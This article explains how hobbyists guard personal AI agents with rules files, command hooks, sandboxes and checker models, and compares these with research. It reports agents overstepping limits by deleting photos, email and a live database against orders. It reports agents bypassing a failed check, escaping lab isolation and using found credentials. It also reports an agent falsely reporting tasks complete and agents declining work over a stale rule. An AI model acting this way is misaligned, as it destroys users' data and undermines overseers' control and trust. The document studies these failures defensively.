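# How hobbyists and small teams keep their own AI agents safe, and where they part from safety research

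## Personal AI agents, the people who build them, and the research on their safety

A personal AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on its owner's computer and accounts. An agent asked to sort a folder of notes opens the folder, moves the files and reports back, whereas a chatbot only replies with advice. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?*: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is anything the surrounding software lets the model use, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account.

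Many individuals and small teams now run AI agents on their own machines, mainly for their own use. They are hobbyists in that sense, even if they write software for a living. Few have a security department, so they devise their own safeguards, such as written rules, programs that block dangerous commands, manual approval of each step, a separate computer for the agent, spending limits, and a second model that checks the first. Researchers in universities and AI companies work on the same dangers. Many of the hobbyists' safeguards have counterparts in the research literature, but some contradict it.

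### One request, step by step

"Tidy my notes folder" is a typical request to an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promotes its Cowork agent with a similar task, in which the agent scans a desktop with more than 180 items, sorts them into five folders and removes a few empty junk files.

The user's message goes first to the harness, the software around the model, which builds a much longer text from it. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness resends the whole conversation every time. At the top it puts a system prompt, sometimes hundreds of lines long, that describes how the model should behave and which tools exist. Many harnesses also add a rules file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with the user's standing instructions, like "Never delete a note without asking me." This text is the earliest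 place to put a safeguard, but written instructions only influence what the model produces and can't force it to comply.

The model then produces more text. For the notes folder, the first output will probably be a request to list the files. Such a request is a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it. Nothing touches the disk until the harness picks the request out of the model's output and runs it.

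Many home-made safeguards act between the request and its execution. The harness can check the request against a denylist of forbidden actions or an allowlist of the only permitted ones. It can run a hook, a small program that starts automatically before each tool call and can block it. It can also stop and show the user a permission prompt, or have a second model judge the request.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines several of these in its auto mode, as Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can read and search files without a further check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because the user can review those edits through version control. A separate model judges whether the user authorised any shell commands, web requests or changes elsewhere on the disk. So the harness would list the notes at once, but a shell command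 to delete half of them would first have to pass the separate model's check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Older descriptions of Claude Code as asking before each command are therefore out of date for those plans.

Once the harness lets a call through, the operating system carries it out, subject to its own permission checks. These checks offer only limited protection. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, point out that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access rights as its user, and can therefore reach the user's passwords and keys. A sandbox narrows this access by limiting which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If the sandbox contains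 only the notes folder, a badly aimed delete command can ruin the notes but cannot reach the family photographs stored next to them.

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to his account, which the AI Incident Database summarises, the agent deleted a folder with roughly 15 years of family photos. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which the agent attributed the loss to a script that ran a delete command on what it "thought was a separate empty folder". An agent's explanation of its own error is generated text, so it carries less weight than a log would. Apple support later helped Davidov recover the files through an iCloud feature. A backup is the only safeguard that still helps after a delete command has run.

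A task usually takes more than one tool call. The harness appends the list of files to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then calls a tool to open a note, the harness appends the contents, and the loop continues until the model answers in plain text instead of calling a tool.

The loop also makes prompt injection possible. Suppose one of the notes is a saved web page, and its writer hid an instruction in it for any agent that might read it. The model receives the user's request and the hidden instruction in a single stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats this mixing of instructions and data as a fundamental weakness of language models. A harness can screen a tool's output before the model receives it. Claude Code's auto mode does this and attaches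 a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. The position paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that depend on a model's judgement.

Users can change the harness and the operating system, which contain almost all the safeguards in this chain, but they usually cannot change the model. According to a United Nations University report on harnesses, the model and harness should therefore be evaluated together, because a less capable model can be more dependable than a stronger one if its harness limits destructive actions and records what happened.

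### What hobbyists run and where they trade advice

Hobbyists mostly use two kinds of software. Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot write and run programs. Self-hosted assistants run continuously on the user's own machine or server, remember things between sessions and take requests through chat apps. The best known of these assistants is OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (2026) recounts that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend side project in November 2025. Le Fil IA's *Meilleurs agents IA personnels en 2026* (2026) summarises a November 2026 ranking that puts Hermes Agent, another open-source assistant, ahead of OpenClaw. The ranking also lists products from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity, and three open-source projects that emphasise security (NanoClaw, IronClaw and ZeroClaw).

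OpenClaw is software that uses an existing AI model and is not a model itself, as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* stresses. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, by a blogger who ran OpenClaw on a small home computer, describes it as a set of system prompts, a connector to services such as Slack and email, and a timer that lets it act on a schedule. The prompts are stored in seven text files that the system updates by itself, so the agent can rewrite some of its own standing instructions.

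Personal agents like OpenClaw differ less from coding agents than they seem to. In *Who is OpenClaw for?*, the engineer uzyn argues that OpenClaw adds little for people who already use a coding agent, since its timer is an ordinary scheduled job and its memory is a set of text files. Vyskočil and colleagues write that the dangers are similar too, because a coding agent on a personal laptop can do the same unintended things as OpenClaw.

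It is hard to say how many hobbyists run their own agents, because the available figures describe related groups. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey about work, in which 59% of 1,100 developers and other professionals used agents on the job, up from 31% a year earlier, and 17% had used OpenClaw. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by August 2026, but a star is a bookmark, and people can star a program without installing it.

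Users' technical skill varies widely. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw and quote a user with no coding knowledge who wanted it to open programs and search the web on its own. About 72% of the posts concerned whether the agent worked, what it could do alone or what it cost. The rest dealt with what it could reach, whether users could review its actions, and who was able to use it. uzyn sees the most trouble among people technical enough to install an assistant but not to understand what they have given it access to. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) identifies the jargon in security reports as an obstacle for people with even less technical background.

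At the other end are professionals, who blur the line between hobbyist and expert. Steinberger had founded a software company before he created OpenClaw. *Guardrails for AI Coding Assistants*, by the developer gayanhewa, describes one set of safeguards for both a main work project and side projects, with a different list of permitted commands for each. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher and director at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her full inbox after trying it on a small one, and told it to check with her before acting. It began deleting her email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, Fortune (2026) reported. She wrote afterwards, "Turns out alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment," in a post that IBTimes UK reproduced in *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

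Hobbyists share advice on a few public sites. According to *Agents Unleashed*, a post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, set off OpenClaw's rise in late January 2026. Mac mini computers then sold out as hobbyists looked for a separate machine to run their agents on. Blogs such as gayanhewa's publish hooks and settings for readers to copy. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) found 162 posts about OpenClaw's security among more than 25,000 on Reddit, and extracted 543 separate suggestions for safeguards from the comments on those 162. They also collected security reports from OpenClaw's GitHub repository, where users and maintainers discuss faults and fixes.

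Package registries distribute ready-made parts for agents. OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, offers skills, which are instructions and code for particular tasks. The United Nations University counted over 13,700 of them, and an OpenClaw agent can search for skills and install them automatically. A registry can therefore deliver protective skills or harmful ones to thousands of users. In a Reddit comment that Akhond and colleagues collected, one user advised, "Create your own skills. Don't trust anything on that store."

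### Three sources of harm

Suppose the notes folder is gone the next morning. The log shows a single delete command, which could have three different causes.

The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as taking the folder for an old copy or reading "tidy" more broadly than the user intended. Anthropic distinguishes misjudging what an action will affect from overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. Its internal log of overeager behaviour includes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Overeagerness counts as a kind of honest mistake because the agent is still working on the user's task.

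An outside attacker may have brought the deletion about, by planting instructions in one of the notes or by publishing a malicious skill.

Or the model may have pursued a goal that neither its user nor an attacker gave it. Vyskočil and colleagues call this the "evil agent" risk. Anthropic wrote in its article on auto mode that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 makes that harder to take as a general reassurance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards in the model, got around their isolation and compromised systems at both companies. The incident is an example of agents attacking the systems meant to contain them, though it happened in a lab's tests rather than in personal use, and an agent can also break out of confinement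 to complete a task someone assigned it.

A check that blocks the delete command works whether the command came from a mistake, an attacker or the model's own aims. The cause matters more when deciding how much to trust the check. Even a crude check helps against mistakes, although overeager agents sometimes get around one. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with the check switched off. Attackers study a safeguard and adapt to it. A model with its own aims might behave well whenever it expected a check, so a long record without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

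Every safeguard on gayanhewa's list is a response to a mistake, usually a near miss. In gayanhewa's view, the risk is that the user stops paying attention, not that the assistant "goes rogue".

### Two strands of research

Agent security research deals with attackers, access rights and isolation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the field's outlook most clearly. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing the rules outside the model. Two of the paper's principles come from older work on computer security. Least privilege means that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. Complete mediation means that a monitor that cannot be bypassed checks every request. The requirements are the same whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, a model's error or misaligned objectives.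 The paper does not cover existential risk or how to remove deceptive behaviour from models. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts threats into flaws inside the agent, outside adversaries and interactions. Model errors and misaligned objectives would presumably both count as flaws inside the agent.

Hobbyists' tools closely resemble this work. A sandbox that holds only the notes folder applies least privilege. A hook that runs before each tool call is an attempt at complete mediation, though it may cover only some of the routes to a file. For example, gayanhewa wrote one hook to stop the agent's file reader from opening files that contain passwords and keys, and another to stop the agent from opening them through the command line.

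Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. *AM-Bench* (2026), for instance, classifies the misbehaviour of agents with a scheme adapted from a theory of human fraud. According to that theory, people commit fraud when they are under pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. For agents, the three factors become perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning. A hobbyist can reduce opportunity by limiting what the agent can reach, but the model's dispositions come largely from training, which its developer finished before the hobbyist used it.

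Hobbyists can also tell the model how to behave. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a paper on a model for agents that run on the user's own device, reprints an OpenClaw system prompt with a short passage headed "Safety". The passage begins "You have no independent goals", forbids self-preservation, replication and power-seeking, and tells the model to pause and ask if instructions conflict. A model that did have its own goals would probably not give them up because of a line in a prompt. Vyskočil and colleagues find that agents follow even ordinary prohibitions only some of the time, and often apologise after breaking one.

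## Written rules, and the habit of adding one after each failure

When an agent breaks a prohibition and then apologises, the obvious response is to write the prohibition down where the agent will read it next time. Adding a line to a rules file takes seconds and no programming. This makes a written rule about the easiest safeguard for a hobbyist to add, but it is also the safeguard that depends most on the model following it.

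### How a rule reaches the model

Besides AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, rules files include OpenClaw's SOUL.md and the code editor Cursor's folder of rules. The harness treats them all in much the same way. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software fetches the relevant text and injects it into the model's context window, the text the model can take into account when producing its next output.

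No part of the harness checks a delete command against a written rule about deleting. How much the rule influences the agent depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the context. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, notes that the vendors' guides describe rule files as advisory and recommend hooks for hard limits.

A rule can also stop working without anyone noticing. Harnesses shorten long conversations to fit the model's context window, and an instruction can get lost when they do. One developer whom Cai and colleagues surveyed checked for this by including a rule that told the agent to call its user by a particular title. If the title disappeared from the replies, the other rules had probably gone too.

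Cai and colleagues also tried to measure compliance. They took 160 rules from open-source projects and checked whether the project's files obeyed each rule in the five commits (saved sets of changes) before a change to the rule and the five after it. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%, so the rule was still broken in more than a quarter of the checks made after the change. Compliance peaked at 76% in the commit that changed the rule and fell to about 65% four or five commits later, possibly because the context had filled up with other material. These percentages don't measure how often agents obey, since people may have written some of the code, and a developer who has just changed a rule is probably working on what it covers.

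### What popular projects write

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports the largest count of rules files. In October 2026, 26.3% of the 22,854 public GitHub repositories it covers had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the root folder. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%.

Every repository in the census had at least 1,000 stars and recent activity, and many have teams of contributors with review procedures to pass on to an agent, so they are not typical hobby projects. A private folder of notes with a CLAUDE.md file in it could not have entered the sample. Hobbyists copy from popular projects, so their files probably have something in common with those in the census, but nobody has done the same count for private files.

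Zarzycki treated each repository's files as one set of instructions. The median set is 818 words long, and one in ten is longer than 3,000. On average, about half the statements in a set are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and documents. The most common specific rule, found in about half of the repositories, is that the agent should verify its work before declaring it finished. About 78% of the sets prohibit something, but prohibitions make up only 16% of the directives (statements that require, forbid or permit something) in a typical set.

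Most directives (74.0%) give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their files. Claude models classified the statements, and Zarzycki checked 60 of them by hand. Zarzycki and the models agreed fairly well on whether a statement was a rule or a description (82–83%) but poorly on its subject area (43–50%). The hand check did not cover whether a statement gives a reason, so the 74.0% figure relies on the models' classification alone.

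Only about a tenth of projects mention a failure, partly because many rules never came from one. A third of the instruction sets showed signs of a generator command, a tool that had inserted its own text, a passage shared with other projects, or an AI-assisted first version. Some of the remaining rules probably came from failures that nobody wrote down.

### From failure to rule

Suppose an agent that manages a notes folder merges two notes with the same title. The user adds "Never merge notes" to the agent's rules file. A week later the agent renames a note and breaks the links to it, and the user adds a line about renaming. After a few months the file has fifty lines and the user can't remember what half of them were for.

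In a survey of 99 developers by Cai and colleagues, 78% reported changing their rules to correct the AI's errors, and 48% said they built up their files by adding a rule only when the AI made a mistake. But when Cai and colleagues coded the reasons for 511 rule changes in open-source projects, only 32, or about 6%, were corrections. Most of the others extended the rules to new parts of a project or supplied missing background. They attribute the difference to people remembering annoying failures better than routine updates. Some corrections may also have been missed, because a researcher reading a project's history often can't recognise a correction unless the developer recorded the failure that prompted it.

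In 22 of the 32 cases where the correction was visible, developers added a new rule. They edited an existing one in only 7. Cai and colleagues call this habit of appending prohibitions instead of rewriting existing text "continuous patching", and warn that it can make the files long and contradictory.

### Why the files keep growing

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 GitHub repositories. These were again public projects, not hobbyists' private ones. The average file's instruction count more than tripled over its lifetime (+226%). Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time, and two thirds of all removed instructions went in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file at once. After a rewrite, files grew faster than before, by 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8%.

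Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding an instruction is always easy, whereas deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. Without the reason, a careful maintainer would have to remove the instruction and see what breaks. This test fails when two instructions cover the same problem, because each looks unnecessary when tested alone and the problem returns only when both are gone. A complete test would therefore have to try every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added instruction. The median file in the sample has 39 instructions, which makes roughly 550 billion combinations.

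The argument can be put as a small model. Let $a$ be the age of an instruction in commits. The chance that a maintainer deletes it at that age is roughly

$$h(a) \approx \rho(a)\,s(a),$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the chance that anyone can still recover the original reason, and $s(a)$ is the chance that the instruction really is superfluous. Chakrabarti assumes that reasons fade at a constant rate, $\rho(a) = e^{-ba}$. The chances of deletion then shrink so quickly that, added up over an unlimited lifetime, they come to a finite total, and some fixed share $S_\infty$ of all instructions survives for good. If maintainers add $A$ instructions per commit, the file's length after $t$ commits is about $A\,S_\infty\,t$, a straight line upwards with no ceiling. Fitted to the repositories, the model gives the reasons a half-life of 3.1 commits and implies that maintainers would never individually delete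 about 75% of instructions.

Older rules were less likely to be deleted than newer ones, which counts against the main rival explanation, that rules are deleted because they go out of date. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the idea that the reason for a rule matters. These findings are only correlations, so Chakrabarti added an experiment in which one model maintained an instruction file for another over 51 rounds. The maintaining model could see complaints about the results but not the requirements. Without notes, its file ended up 211% larger than the reference instructions. When it could attach comments recording why it had added each instruction, the file ended up 1.4% larger. Both versions satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements. The comments never reached the model doing the work, so they took up none of its context.

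Hardly anyone keeps such notes. Chakrabarti found a record of the original reasoning for 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki's census found reasons for a much larger share, a quarter of directives, presumably because it counted any stated reason, while Chakrabarti looked for why the maintainer had added the line. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found that open-source projects' policies on AI use, which are written for human contributors, get longer as maintainers revise them, just as instructions for agents do.

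It is less clear how much a long file weakens its rules. Chakrabarti cites benchmarks in which models follow instructions less well when given more requirements at once. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which neither the file's length nor contradictions within it had a statistically significant effect on obedience. The tests differ because a single benchmark answer may have to meet every requirement at once, whereas most lines in a rules file are irrelevant to any given task. For a hobbyist, the more certain problem is probably that nobody knows anymore which rules matter.

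### Six weeks of one person's rules

The study closest to a hobbyist's situation is Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's record of a personal system. The system was a private repository of text files and small scripts for job applications, language study and administrative deadlines, and three agent tools edited it daily. Over six weeks in September and October 2026, the owner strictly followed the usual practice of adding a rule after each failure. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could plausibly recur, the owner turned the fix into either a written rule or an automatic check, and logged the reason.

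The ledger lists 118 failures. The largest group, with 48, is outdated documentation, though 35 of those entries date from a single day when the owner ran two full audits. Without that day, outdated documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures. Agents stated a wrong fact 20 times. Only 6 failures involved a destructive or risky action, and only 4 involved a risk to secrets or privacy. The owner fixed 23 of the failures with a written rule, 38 with code or configuration, and 57 by correcting the document. At least 39 recurred in some form. Only 8 are known to have stayed fixed for a week or more, and it is unclear from the records whether the other 71 recurred.

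The rule text grew much as expected from Chakrabarti's figures. The main file went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, and the owner then added a check that capped its size. The file shrank, but the rules moved into other files that agents load when a task calls for them. The total word count rose from 4,921 to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut it by about a third, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks. The owner had been logging reasons all along, but this didn't prevent the growth. Perhaps reasons help only when they are next to the rule, as in Chakrabarti's experiment, or when somebody uses them to decide which rules to remove.

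Stale text matters because an agent takes its own instructions as true. The owner therefore had a model audit the documentation once a month, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this audit against 47 statements known to be out of date. A single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found half of them on average, and three runs together found 64%. All nine runs, across three models, missed the same 12 statements. Nearly everything the audits reported was correct. The one-half figure may be too high, because an earlier audit by a model had supplied 22 of the 47 statements. The owner also planted 20 errors. Across the nine runs, the audits caught obsolete file paths 80% of the time, but an outdated deadline only a third of the time.

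Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures by rebuilding the repository as it stood just before each fix and giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task again, three times without the fix and three times with it.

| Past failure | The fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving item counts out of date after adding a file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined the task) |
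| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a version-control command | Command guard | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Only the out-of-date counts recurred. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that lessons may stay in place after the failures that led to them have stopped, because newer models no longer make the mistake and users have no prompt to remove the rule. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the five scenarios, the reversed decision, removed a written rule and then put the agent in a position to make the mistake. Three runs without a failure can't rule out one that happens one time in ten. The tests also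 used Sonnet, while a different model had made most of the original mistakes.

The refusals in the last row came from another rule. The repository contained an instruction to stop non-essential work when a deadline was near. Old deadlines looked imminent in the replay, so the agent declined in 7 of the 30 runs. A written rule can evidently have a strong effect, even in situations its writer never imagined. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in model use, so anyone who keeps a rules file under version control could run this kind of test. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests noting with each rule which model made it necessary, and repeating the test after an upgrade.

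### When obedience does the damage

Even if agents mostly follow the files, their work may not improve. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming tasks from real projects, using four combinations of agent and model. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a model lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Generated files raised the cost by 20% or more, and developers' files by up to 19%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer ones have since replaced.

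The agents did act on the instructions. They used a particular package manager 1.6 times per task on average when an instruction file mentioned it, and almost never when no file did. With an instruction file present, they also ran more tests, read more files and spent more effort on reasoning. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that such files are useful for conventions an agent could not guess, and that people should leave out what the project's ordinary documentation already contains.

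*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) addressed safety more directly, and Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment began. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on small programs under three conditions: with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri then ran tests that the agents could not see. Permission prompts were off, so the experiment measured the file's effect without them.

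Three of the agents scored about the same with the rules file as without it. Codex CLI fell from 99.0% of the hidden tests to 67.7%, although it passed all of them under the neutral file. Two of the rules clashed. One required an idempotency key, a code attached to a request so that sending it twice has only one effect, for any operation that someone might repeat by accident. The other required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the key to parts of the programs where the task hadn't mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI passed its own tests and reported the task complete while more than half of the hidden tests were failing.

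Dhuri had not planned the clash, and the agent's reading was defensible, because the file also required the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The 11 steps come from only four programs, and in each the first mistake carried over into later steps, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen. But a hobbyist who adds a line after each failure is quite likely to write two rules that conflict in some situation, and different agents may resolve the conflict differently. The file also had no measurable benefit to offset the loss, because the agents produced no real bugs of the kinds Dhuri checked for under any condition.

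The security part of the experiment tested three of the agents in four situations that might tempt them to cross a boundary: a service that had refused them, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in material they had to read, and an invented software package that a project file recommended. For these tests, the rules file included an extra line about the relevant boundary. In the first three situations, a gate, which was a program with no model in it, sat between the agent and the service and blocked forbidden requests. Agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked them all.

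Dhuri's experiment doesn't show whether the rules file itself restrained the agents. Dhuri meant to run these situations both with and without the gate, but a script error meant that agents with the rules file and agents with no file always ran behind it. Only agents with the neutral file ran without a gate. In the package scenario, which had no gate, no agent added the package, either with the rules file or without a file. There were also too few runs to reach a verdict under the registered plan, so the error mattered less than it might seem.

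One result hints that written rules have an effect. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all 5 runs without a file and in 4 of 5 with the neutral file. With the rules file, which forbade using credentials the agent had not been given, no such token reached the service. In one of those runs, though, the agent tried to use an administrator's token from a backup file to call the destructive route, and the gate blocked it. If a larger test shows the same pattern, a written prohibition reduces this behaviour considerably but does not eliminate it.

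### The Replit deletion

The case people usually cite of an agent not following an instruction is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and hosts programs in the browser, and he posted about it every day. On the ninth day he reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when he had told the agent to change nothing. In screenshots he published, the agent acknowledged that it had been told not to make changes without permission and wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and the restore worked.

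Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a public reply that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable and said should never be possible. Lemkin said the agent had disregarded repeated orders and then misled him, and he complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. Masad focused instead on the agent's ability to reach the live database while working on a development version. He announced automatic separation of the two databases and a mode for planning without touching the code, and he pointed to the existing one-click restore.

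Their accounts are consistent, and both suggest that the instruction was the wrong tool. Lemkin had stated it clearly more than once, and Replit's main remedies made the action impossible for the agent instead of rewording the prohibition. The agent's talk of panic is generated text, like the Cowork agent's explanation of the lost photographs, so why it ran the command is still unclear. This was also a single incident on a hosted service with a 2025 model, so it shows that a clear instruction can fail but not how often.

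### Rules that laboratories train in

AI companies also write rules for their models. Anthropic has a long document called Claude's constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Like a hobbyist's rules file, these describe in prose how the model should behave, but the companies use them in training. In the method Anthropic described in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the developers use those judgements in further training.

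A principle learned in training affects the model in every session, whether or not a rules file loads, and it can't drop out when the harness shortens a conversation. Most hobbyists can only give the model instructions at run time, because few run an open-weight model and train it further. The developer's training also determines how much weight the model gives a user's instructions, so a model upgrade can change how well a rules file works even if the file stays the same.

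The 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance, on the expectation that a model that understands a rule will handle unforeseen cases better. Three quarters of the directives in Zarzycki's census have no such explanation. A reason might have helped Codex CLI recognize that the rule about repeated requests was meant for payments. But Zarzycki points out that nobody has yet shown that reasons in a rules file change what agents do. Training doesn't enforce rules either, and Anthropic still has a separate model check Claude Code's commands.

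### Preferences and limits

Rules files work well for preferences. An agent can't guess that its user wants dates at the start of file names, or which package manager a project uses, but one sentence in the file is usually enough to tell it. If the agent forgets, the user loses a minute correcting it.

When a rule sets a limit on what an agent may do, breaking it once may cause all the damage the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose an agent obeys "never delete a note without asking me" on 99% of the occasions when it matters. If the occasions are independent, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 100 of them is 63%. That rate of obedience would be excellent for a formatting rule, but it is poor protection for a note that has no other copy.

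Developers seem to discover this for themselves. In the projects that Cai and colleagues studied, rules about security practices rarely changed, but 62% of the changes were deletions. The researchers think developers drop abstract demands such as "write secure code" because they don't work well as prompts, and rely on testing tools instead. They recommend rules with a clear trigger and a definite action. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a system called ContextCov, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by converting written instructions into executable checks.

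Limits still belong in the file. A prohibition that works most of the time prevents most of the accidents, and it prompts the agent to ask when it would otherwise have guessed. But it needs a backup for when the agent doesn't follow it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository had a written ban on em-dashes in cover letters, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 5, put one in anyway. An automatic check rejected the letter, and the agent took the dash out.

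## Programs that check each command before it runs

The check that rejected the cover letter ran only when the agent tried to save its work. That is early enough to catch an em-dash, but too late to stop the agent from deleting a folder. Preventing a deletion requires a pre-tool hook, which checks the command before the harness runs it.

### From proposed call to verdict

Suppose the agent tidying the notes folder proposes a shell command that deletes an old subfolder. Claude Code first looks in the user's settings for hooks that apply to such a command. A hook's entry names a tool and can add a condition. One example hook in Anthropic's documentation runs only for shell commands that start with `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files.

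The harness starts the hook and passes it the name of the tool and the tool's input, which for a shell command includes the exact text the model proposed. The hook compares this text with its rules and returns a decision. According to jaan-to's copy of the reference, the decision can be allow, deny or ask, with a reason attached, and the hook can also change the input before the tool runs. "Ask" leads to a permission prompt. A typical hook works roughly like this:

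```
check(call):
    if call.tool is not the shell:        return allow
    command = tidy_up(call.command)
    if command matches a safe pattern:    return allow
    if command matches a forbidden one:   return deny, reason, safer option
    if command matches a doubtful one:    return ask, reason
    return allow                          # no rule covers it
```

When a hook denies a command, the model receives the hook's reason instead of the command's output, and the agent can try something else, according to *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents. The wording of the reason makes a large difference. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of an enforcement system that differed only in whether they explained a refusal. After the system detected a violation, agents went on to comply in 97.7% of cases when it explained the violation, but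 in only 31.4% when it gave a generic error message, presumably because a bare error looks like a technical fault to get around.

Hooks are no longer specific to one product. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex now uses almost the same names for its hook events as Claude Code, which makes it easier to write one hook for both.

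### Matching the text of a command

The simplest hooks search the command for forbidden text. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's personal system, for example, used a Python script that compared every shell command with a list of text patterns. All three of the owner's agent tools ran it.

One pattern was meant to block `git reset --hard`, a command in the version-control program Git that returns a project's files to their last saved version and discards any edits made since. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that the pattern both blocked harmless commands and missed dangerous ones. It blocked a harmless edit to the documentation because the command line quoted the forbidden words, as a commit message like "Warn against git reset --hard" would. The same false alarm happened again weeks later.

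The pattern also required "reset" to come directly after "git". Git accepts some options between the two words, such as one that names the folder to work in. A command with that option does the same damage, but the pattern did not match it.

A looser pattern would have caught the second command but produced more false alarms like the first. The guard compares characters, but a command's effect depends on how the shell parses it, so no change to the pattern can eliminate both misses and false alarms.

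The guard was still useful. In 74 Claude Code sessions between 20 September and 14 October 2026, it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions (which remove a folder and everything in it) and all four attempted force-pushes (which overwrite the history of a shared copy). Hassanzadeh Aliabadi does not explain why the other six deletions went through. The guard may have missed them, or its rules may have permitted them. It is also unclear how many of the 17 blocked commands would have destroyed anything valuable, since deleting a folder of temporary files is routine. But the agents issued 23 of these commands in 25 days of ordinary work, so a hook of this kind would have many commands to check.

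### Parsing what the command does

Some hobbyist projects, such as cc-safety-net, try to parse a command before judging it. The project began after Claude Code "silently wiped out hours of progress", according to its earlier readme (CC Safety Net, *Claude Code Safety Net*). Its hook separates a command into the program, its options and its targets, so the order of the options doesn't matter. It also unpacks commands nested up to ten levels deep, according to *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* (Vaughan, 2026). The package page (kenryu, 2026, *cc-safety-net*) lists about 148,000 downloads a month in November 2026. That figure includes professional users as well as hobbyists, and may count the same person many times.

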